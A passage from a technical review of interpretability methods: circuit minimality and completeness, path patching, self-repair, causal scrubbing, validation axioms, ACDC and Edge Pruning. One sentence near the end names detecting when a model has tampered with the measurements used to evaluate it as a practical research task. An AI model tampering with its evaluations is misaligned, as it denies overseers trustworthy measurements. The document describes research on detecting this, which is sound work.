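The circuit alone comes within 0.46 of the full model, a gap of 13%. In the node-by-node test, the minimality score of a node v is |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|, where K is a set of nodes removed first. The paper misprints this formula in its main text but gives it correctly beside the results. Every head in the circuit reaches at least 1% of the model's original score, but the researcher may choose a different K for each head. The appendix lists these choices, some of which appear below.

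| Head v | Removed first (K) | Score with v | Score without v | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate token | The other duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 10.7, negative name mover | The other negative head | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 11.2, backup name mover | Name movers and other backup heads | 1.37 | 0.95 | 12% |
| 9.9, name mover | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
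| 9.6, name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0, backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Allowing any K lets backup heads qualify, but it also weakens the claim. There are 25 other heads, so each head has about 34 million possible sets K and needs only one that works. The results show that every head matters in some damaged version of the circuit, possibly a severely damaged one. Head 9.0 passes by changing the score by 0.04 in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability. A head with no effect would still fail, but one with a small incidental effect might pass. The 1% figure means little without knowing how heads outside the circuit would do on the same test, which is a question for significance tests.

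The table has two other oddities. Removing 9.6, one of the three heads that are supposed to write the answer, raises the score, and the head passes only because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. In the row for 9.9, K is empty, so the score with v should equal the intact circuit's score. The table gives 2.62, but a gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. This discrepancy is larger than the effects that let many of the heads pass.

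A full test of completeness would cover all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so the researchers tested only a sample. Ten random sets and the seven classes of heads produced only small gaps. Then they built sets greedily, at each step drawing ten of the remaining heads at random and adding the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The researchers couldn't explain the effect of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

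A longer search for K can only help a circuit meet the minimality criterion, which needs just one K that works for each node, but it can only make the circuit fail the completeness criterion, which has to hold for every K.

The researchers also tested a naive circuit that omits the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and a gap of only 0.1. Choosing by faithfulness and size alone would therefore favor it over the full circuit. Part of its advantage comes from omissions that offset each other. Removing the two negative heads from the full circuit raises the score to 4.07, and removing the other 11 brings it back to within 0.1 of the model's. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes shows that the naive circuit is incomplete, because it harms the circuit much more than the model. When greedy search chooses the heads to remove,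 the two circuits do about equally badly.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name has occurred twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary was tired" lowered the score from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%. A whole-model explanation does not yield this prediction, so the result is better evidence against triviality than any of the scores above. Wang and colleagues concede, however, that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

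### Path patching as a hypothesis test

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned path patching into a test of any claim about which paths matter. A hypothesis divides the paths from input to output into important and unimportant ones. The researcher copies shared parts of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input, then feeds the original input to the important paths and a different one to the unimportant paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

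Suppose a network computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, where f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples it. For the input 1, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. The hypothesis that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output implies that the path through f₀ and then f₁ is unimportant. To test this, we change the input on that path to 5 and leave the other three paths at 1. The output becomes 3 × (10 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 36, a change of 24 that the hypothesis does not explain. Changing the input to 5 on every path gives 60, a total change of 48. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 24/48, or 50%.

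If the hypothesis is that all four paths are important, no path receives the input 5, the output stays at 12, and the proportion explained is 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this holds by definition. The test acts only on the paths that a hypothesis dismisses, so a hypothesis that lists every path leaves nothing to test. The researchers guard against this outside the test by comparing errors between hypotheses with the same number of paths, and otherwise preferring the one with fewer.

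Their own study of induction heads, which continue repeated text, shows how tempting it can be to enlarge a hypothesis. In a model with two layers of eight heads, the textbook account explained 28% of the two induction heads' effect. Adding paths in three rounds raised this to 49%, 55% and then 74%. A rising percentage is weak evidence for a hypothesis when each round also brings it closer to the whole model, but the researchers had reasons for the additions, because they could see which words the hypothesis failed on. They found that one head promoted words that had appeared earlier even when the surrounding text didn't match, and the last round added the paths this would require.

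A curve of accuracy against circuit size is more informative than a single percentage. For prompts that GPT-2 small completes with a range of numbers, two of its 144 attention heads recovered 73% of the effect and eight recovered 98%. The whole model's score would not show that the other 136 heads could add only 2%, which is a reason to leave them out.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that errors can cancel in Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which compares average scores. A circuit whose scores are too high on some prompts and too low on others may match the model on average. Computing the size of the difference on each prompt before averaging avoids this.

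However, no choice of metric helps with redundancy. Suppose a majority vote among five identical components determines the output. Any three of them explain 100%, as do all five. If we prefer fewer paths, we will select one of the ten possible trios and leave out two components that do the same work.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before then wrote the right name. The researchers kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like name movers, but two attend equally to both names and one attends more to the wrong name.

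Whether such heads are superfluous depends on what the explanation is for. Niels and Iván describe a model that needs node A and either B₁ or B₂, where B₁ suppresses B₂ while B₁ is working. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful because B₂ contributes nothing in the intact model. But the circuit is incomplete, because removing B₁ breaks it, while the full model still works because B₂ takes over. We can therefore omit B₂ when explaining how the model reaches its answer, but must include it to predict what happens when someone disables B₁. Niels and Iván consider it defensible either to require backups or not to.

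Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* reports the same compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation.

Much of the compensation also happens without a backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, although no other component has taken over the head's function. The negative name movers work like this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 10.7 mostly lowers the logits of words that earlier components are about to copy from the text. Once the name movers are gone, the negative heads have little to suppress, and this accounts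 for 39% of the repair on the indirect object task. The backup heads use a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured repair for single heads on general text in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect on the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. On average the repair was incomplete, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original effect. One cause is normalization. Before computing logits, the model divides its final vector by a quantity proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head whose output aligns with that of the other components shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution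 of this arithmetic side effect at very roughly 30%. They recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the vector's length most.

They also point out that the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text even without ablation. So "backup" describes their role only on one narrow set of prompts, and a head that seems inactive on those prompts may be active on other text.

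Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that a researcher will select them anyway. But many of the 26 heads are borderline.

A weak ablation result can mean that the model has backup mechanisms or that the heads were poorly chosen. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, selected six heads for the indirect object task, found that ablating them lowered the score by only 22%, and concluded that the model has backup mechanisms. But ablating six random heads lowered it by 28.8%, so the result could also reflect a poor choice of heads. The method used to find a circuit can matter just as much. Li and Subramani report an average necessity of 0.59 for circuits from one method and 0.14 for circuits from another, on the same models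 and tasks. Switching between zero and mean ablation changed either figure by only 0.03.

A more direct check is to delete a circuit from the graph and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many components, as the paper notes.

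Strong ablation results can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary. The neurons supply a near-constant signal that later components rely on, and there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

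### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces incompleteness to how components combine. It adds the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used. For two inputs that are each worth 1, the outputs are as follows.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
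| One input corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show why testing the necessity of single components fails for OR gates. Removing either input alone has exactly zero effect, so no threshold can detect it. The last two rows show that restoring one input at a time fails for AND gates in the same way. Both experiments detect the inputs of ADDER gates.

A method that deletes edges one at a time will delete one input of an OR gate and keep the other, which has become essential. The order of the search determines which input stays in the circuit. A method that estimates the effect of every edge from the intact model will miss both inputs.

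The remedy is to run both experiments and combine the results. Edges that only ablation detects belong to AND gates, edges that only restoration detects belong to OR gates, and edges that both detect belong to ADDER gates. This avoids testing every combination of components and adds little computation. The labels are reliable only if the two searches keep similar numbers of edges. If the ablation search keeps many more, some ADDER edges will be mislabeled as AND edges, so Chen and colleagues matched the numbers.

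Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including indirect object identification, for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing circuits found by ablation alone. They call this completeness, but it is a test of necessity and doesn't cover every subset. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the indirect object task, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 510 with one method, 127 with another and 15 with the third. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function and the AND gates heads with different functions, as we would expect if the labels correspond to something real.

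Faithfulness didn't improve noticeably, which is unsurprising because one input of each OR gate is enough for a faithful circuit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical. Their method protects redundant components from deletion, but it doesn't remove all padding. Suppose two components add u and −u to the output, where u depends on the prompt. Corrupting either one changes the output, and so does restoring either one when both are corrupted. The method will therefore label both as inputs of an ADDER gate, so they can pass as necessary even though together they contribute nothing.

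Whether components look redundant also depends on the metric. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". For each question he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the right answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, which removes the need to choose K. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

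However, the neurons' effects roughly added up when measured in logits, as in an ADDER gate. Addition alone can produce alternatives when the outcome is a choice between two answers. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 2, any two of them will reverse it, so the four neurons form two separate pairs that each suffice. A larger lead should leave fewer alternatives. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, though he chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

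## Causal scrubbing and hypotheses that claim too little

Path patching tests which routes through a network matter, but it can't test a claim about what a component computes, because it leaves the values on the important routes unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022, describes a method that can. If an explanation is right, certain activations should be interchangeable, so a researcher swaps them all at once and checks whether the network still performs well. The explanation alone determines which swaps the test includes, so a researcher who claims less faces an easier test.

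### How the swapping works

The behaviour to explain is an average over a dataset, usually of a model's loss (its error on the task). A hypothesis has three parts, h = (G, I, c).

- G is the computation graph of the model, including the final step that computes the loss.
- I is the interpretation, usually a smaller graph whose nodes are features a person can understand.
- c is the correspondence, which assigns each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have one too.

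The correspondence implies only that if two inputs have the same value of a feature, the matching node's activations on those inputs are interchangeable. It doesn't specify which activation stands for which value. Under the hypothesis, nodes of G with no counterpart in I are irrelevant, so they can take their activations from any input.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, uses a model that receives three numbers. Under their hypothesis, node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is, while the third number and a node C don't matter. Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works backwards.

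1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. D should represent "true" for this input. Draw another input for which it also does, say (8, 0, 4).
3. A now has to match (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3. Draw an input that matches, such as (4, 9, 1), and let A read the 4. B has to match (8, 0, 4) on the second number, which doesn't exceed 3, so draw an input such as (1, 2, 6) and let B read the 2.
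4. Give C, and every connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, values from random inputs.
5. Compute the activations forward from these values, and then the loss using the label from step 1. Repeat with many starting inputs and average.

If the hypothesis is right, A still represents "true" and B "false", so D represents "true" and the loss barely changes. One run can combine pieces of many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's experiments.

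The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model). L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss when researchers pair the model's outputs with labels from other inputs. The score is 100% when the swaps leave the average loss unchanged, but it can also be negative or exceed 100%.

### Why the whole model passes again

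Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 different inputs. The number of possible replacements for an activation depends on what the hypothesis implies about the component.

| Role of the component under the hypothesis | Permitted replacements |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Its activation on any of the 1,000 inputs |
| Represents a yes-or-no feature, true of half the inputs | Its activation on any of 500 inputs |
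| Represents the exact input | Only its own activation |

The whole-model explanation extends the case in the last row to every component. If I is a copy of G, each node represents its own exact value, so the procedure may replace an activation only with an identical one. Every node then receives the same values as in the original run, and the scrubbed loss equals the original loss for any network.

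The restatement passes for the same reason. Its interpretation has an input and one node for whatever the network computes. No other input agrees with the original on everything, so the network runs unchanged.

Lookup tables pass because the method lets researchers rewrite either graph, as long as the new version gives the same value on every input in the dataset. Rewriting is often useful, for example to split a component's output into a predicted part and a remainder and then test whether only the predicted part matters. But an appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that a lookup table is also a valid rewrite. If the model makes no errors, the loss is always zero, and because G ends in the loss, G can be rewritten as a function that always outputs zero and represents none of the network's computation.

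According to the appendix, causal scrubbing checks only whether a given interpretation is faithful and isn't meant to ensure that it describes a mechanism. The appendix favours more specific explanations, other things being equal, but doesn't define specificity. Researchers are meant to start with a broad hypothesis that fits the behaviour and then make it more specific while watching the score. A trivial explanation is a harmless starting point for this process, but the score gives researchers no reason to move on from it.

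### Scores for parentheses and repeated text

Redwood Research first tried the method by testing a three-part hypothesis about a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

- Claim 1: three attention heads supply the answer. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
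- Claim 2: the first two heads rely on a single position, where an earlier head has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
- Claim 3: the third head combines separate checks made at every position.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The model's output indicates whether the string is balanced | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

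The first row is a restatement, so it scores 100% by construction. The last row includes everything in the rows above it and would tell a reader the most about the model, but it has the lowest score. Some of its details are wrong, since a correct hypothesis would score 100% however specific it was. The researchers suspected that it left out some pathways and that its features only approximated those the model uses. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether a hypothesis is less accurate or exposes more of its errors.

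It is also unclear how good 72% is. The model is very confident, so shuffling its labels produces an enormous loss, and almost anything looks good by comparison. The scrubbed model's loss at 72% was 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the actual frequency in the dataset, would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model therefore predicts worse than a constant does, though its outputs may still carry information about the string.

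A wrong feature can also score well if it usually agrees with the right one. An early version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%. The researchers noted that they could not have told from this score alone that something was missing.

The second test concerned induction heads, again in a model with two layers of eight heads. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. In the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from a head that attends to the previous token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that these three claims recovered 51%, 90% and 79% when tested one at a time, but only 35% together. The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times.

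| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys also draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads contribute to queries and keys without restriction | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but for queries, three heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

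Each of the first three revisions let more information through and raised the score. More revisions of this kind would eventually include the whole model and score 100%. The researchers stopped because they thought the 91% version specified too little, and they sensibly accepted a lower score in exchange for a more specific claim.

These experiments also used less of the method than the parenthesis experiments did. The interpretation was a copy of the model's graph without the edges considered irrelevant, and each remaining node represented its own exact value, so the only effective swaps were on the supposedly irrelevant paths, as in path patching.

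### False hypotheses with perfect scores

A vague hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing can be true, but Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for false hypotheses that also pass. They built small computation graphs by hand, so they knew the correct explanation of each one.

The method did well on their first test, a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and orders that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses. All 24 orders give the same total, so the method can distinguish explanations with the same output if they specify the intermediate steps.

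Causal scrubbing can't test steps that are hidden inside a node. In one example, a graph computed whether 1/x₀ was less than 1/x₁, while the hypothesis said it computed whether x₀ was greater than x₁. The two answers are always the same for positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss was 0. Similarly, a single node labelled "sorts the list" fits every sorting algorithm.

In two further examples, the hypothesis passes even though it gives the wrong output. In the first, the inputs are pairs of bits and the label is their exclusive or. The network returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Under this hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random.

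| Input | Label | Network's output | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both columns average 0.5, so the hypothesis appears to explain the loss completely. This example is a little unfair, because the network does no better than chance, so there is no performance to recover.

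The second example avoids that problem. The network should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number with −1 or +1 at random. A quarter of the time a +1 becomes −1, which corrects the mistake, and the error is 0. A quarter of the time a −1 becomes +1, and the error is 4. The rest of the time the number doesn't change, and the error is 2. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

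Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual inputs, which would expose both hypotheses. They also advise caution with models that perform poorly, because when a model makes many errors, the swaps have more chances to correct some of them. But the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives a reason for using averages. Matching every output would require explaining the model's random noise, so even an untrained network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation.

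The appendix describes a more troubling case, in which a false hypothesis supplies information that the model lacks. The model is asked for one bit of a scrambled number, which it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average over both kinds of round is 0.25 points.

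The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 1, scrubbing can therefore substitute the output from another hard round whose answer is 1, or from an easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half of the replacements come from easy rounds, and these are always correct, so the average in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. In easy rounds it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the guesses become "I don't know". The overall average is about 2.6, ten times the real one. A gain this large would look suspicious by itself, but a smaller one could hide a shortfall elsewhere in the hypothesis.

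### Letting an adversary add details

The appendix proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific. A swap is then allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition allow it. If some addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the kind of round matters. Swaps then stay within hard rounds or within easy rounds, and the average returns to 0.25. Something similar happened in the parenthesis experiments when the researchers divided the third head's input at each position into terms and drew these from different strings. The score rose from 77% to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific, because mixing the terms disrupted signals that the hypothesis left out. An adversary could require the terms to be drawn from the same string, which would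 restore the 77%.

This adversary can also defeat the exclusive-or example by adding that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. The scrubbed network is then wrong on half of the inputs whose second bit is 0 and on all of those whose second bit is 1, which raises the average error from 0.5 to 0.75.

But no such addition exposes the hypothesis about the network that adds 2. Within any group of inputs the adversary chooses, swaps from +1 to −1 are as common as swaps from −1 to +1, so the average error remains 2. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested a stronger adversary that chooses the worst permitted swap instead of drawing one at random. This adversary could always change the last number to +1, which makes the error 4 on half of the inputs and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3.

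Neither adversary can rule out the whole-model explanation or the restatement. These explanations permit no swap that changes an activation, so even the worst permitted swap is harmless, and adding details only removes permitted swaps. The repair therefore catches false claims and omissions, but not vagueness. The appendix lists how to reward specific hypotheses as an open question. It suggests only a limit on how far a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, or randomness, of the swapped inputs, which would prevent a researcher from forbidding almost every swap.

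The adversary's additions must also fit the original hypothesis's graph, and no one knew how to combine hypotheses that rewrite the network in incompatible ways. The Alignment Research Center, whose work on heuristic explanations influenced causal scrubbing, had tried and failed to solve this problem. The restriction matters for lookup tables because an adversary can point to the network's real components only if the graph contains them. Finding no harmful addition may also only mean that the search was too short, as with greedy search for damaging sets of heads. According to the appendix, rejecting every false explanation is probably NP-hard.

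### Checking the intermediate steps

Causal scrubbing compares only the loss at the end. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose axioms that also compare the intermediate steps. They divide the network into steps and require an interpretation with the same number of steps. Abstraction functions, α, turn activations into the interpretation's symbols, and concretization functions, γ, turn symbols into activations.

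Let Nᵢ(x) be the network's state after i steps on input x, Hᵢ(x) the interpretation's state after i steps, and hᵢ the interpretation's ith step. The four axioms require the following to match for every i.

| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) and Hᵢ(x), the states after both have run from the beginning |
| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) and hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))), the states when the interpretation carries out only step i |
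| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the interpretation replaces its first i steps |
| 4. Component replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the interpretation replaces only step i |

Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. The axioms about single steps don't guarantee the ones about prefixes, because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to 50%.

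Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. With at most five variables, there are 32 assignments to consider. They found that the first part of the model reads the formula's clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second part then evaluate the formula under various assignments. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. The researchers described the neurons in two ways, with a simple rule (the neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula) and with decision trees, which can express more complex conditions.

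| Upper bound on the error rate | Simple rule | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| State of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |

A researcher who looked only at final answers would choose the simple rule and couldn't detect that it describes the neurons much less accurately.

The axioms still don't exclude trivial explanations. If a researcher treats the whole network as one step, all four require only that the outputs match, which a lookup table satisfies. Palumbo and colleagues require the interpretation to be a program that humans can understand, but they leave that judgement outside the axioms because they consider it subjective. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if the translation functions α and γ are too flexible. In the example with 1/x₀ and 1/x₁, the axioms can reject the wrong hypothesis if α and γ have to be linear, but without that restriction α can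 compute the reciprocal itself.

The axioms can also become too easy to satisfy, depending on how a researcher defines a match. The first two axioms compare discrete symbols, so continuous values must be rounded or grouped. Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition. They treated two intermediate states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream, and found no mismatches. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on essentially every input. Grouping states by their effects is useful because it ignores variation that never affects the answer, but, as they acknowledge, it also makes the internal comparison more like a comparison of outputs.

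Redundancy can hide errors here, as it does when researchers ablate one component at a time. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that covers replacing arbitrary groups of components together, but it has no efficient test. Causal scrubbing handles this case better because it makes all its swaps at once.

### Faithfulness scores or downstream tasks

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later said his biggest regret about the work was thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. He couldn't tell whether a middling score meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor factors missing. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing between two mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. Developers similarly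 train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write well.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he thought its main contribution was to show that explanations that had seemed convincing scored poorly, which helped persuade Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later. He doubted that anyone had produced, or would produce, a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed important to him. He recommended that researchers who use a model's internals measure their success on practical tasks, such as weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it.

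Testing explanations on practical tasks, such as finding inputs that fool a network, would rule out the trivial ones that causal scrubbing accepts. Knowing that every part of the network matters, or that the network computes what it computes, doesn't help anyone find such inputs. But success on a task doesn't prove understanding, since people can also find these inputs by trial and error.

A commenter replied that the method had been more useful than the review suggested, at least on small models. The commenter had used it to check published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic, and these held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. Shlegeris accepted that such uses existed, and the commenter agreed that low scores were partly why few people had adopted the method. An earlier commenter had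 worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test for a genuine circuit. Shlegeris was unsympathetic, because someone who believes a hypothesis should expect the swaps it permits to be harmless.

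## Automated circuit search with a penalty on size

So far, researchers have written the explanations themselves, and those who wanted a small circuit relied on their own judgement to keep it small. Search algorithms look for circuits that are faithful and small, so they should reject the whole-model explanation automatically. How much padding they remove depends on how they weigh faithfulness against size.

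### ACDC and its threshold

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which later methods use as a baseline. ACDC needs a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that doesn't, and a threshold τ. It compares the circuit with the model using KL divergence, which is 0 when both give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

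1. Start with the full graph as the circuit H.
2. Begin at the output node and work back towards the input, one node at a time.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge e and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Delete the edge for good if D(M‖H∖e) − D(M‖H) < τ, where D is the average divergence from the model M. Otherwise, restore it.

As τ approaches zero, ACDC deletes only edges whose removal leaves the divergence unchanged or lowers it, so any edge that helps agreement stays, however small or incidental its effect. If τ is larger than any increase in divergence the search encounters, ACDC deletes every edge. Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm on a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. The score in the last column is the logit of the right name minus that of a wrong one.

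| τ | Edges kept | Divergence from the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The smallest circuit is nearly the same as a 37-edge circuit that other researchers had found by hand. But both have negative scores, so on average they rank a wrong name above the correct one. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has found a good one.

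On the indirect object task, ACDC with τ = 0.0575 returned nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, but it missed the negative name movers. Lowering τ to 0.00398 added them, but the circuit then had 443 of the graph's 32,923 edges and included many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed. ACDC's best result was on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

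The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, not the total increase. The final divergence is the sum of the changes from all the deletions, so it could in principle reach τ times the number of deletions. For the 34-edge circuit, that is 0.095 × 1,343, or about 128. The actual divergence is 1.2, far below the limit that τ guarantees.

Greedy deletion also does not necessarily find the smallest circuit. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the right answer, one with three edges and one with five. If ACDC tests the short route first, it deletes that route and returns the five edges of the long one. Changing τ won't help, since these deletions don't hurt performance. Only the order of testing matters here, and Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order affected their results. A single greedy pass may also leave unnecessary components in the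 circuit, as the earlier examples of cancelling components showed.

### Learning which edges to keep

Other methods consider all the edges at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ, where y is its value on the original prompt and ỹ its value on the corrupted one. The model's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

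D(M‖C) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the sparsity (the share of edges removed) and t is a target that rises during training. The method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty when sparsity falls short of the target. At the end, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

On a version of the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning removed 98.8% of the edges and matched the faithfulness ACDC had after removing 96.8%, so its circuit was less than half the size of ACDC's. When both removed 96.6%, the divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69.

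Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". They searched for one circuit with prompts that gave instructions and another with prompts that gave worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
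| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges that both share | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the edges and come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on their own kind of prompt. Accuracy somewhat overstates how closely they match the model, because each gives the model's answer on only about 90% of prompts.

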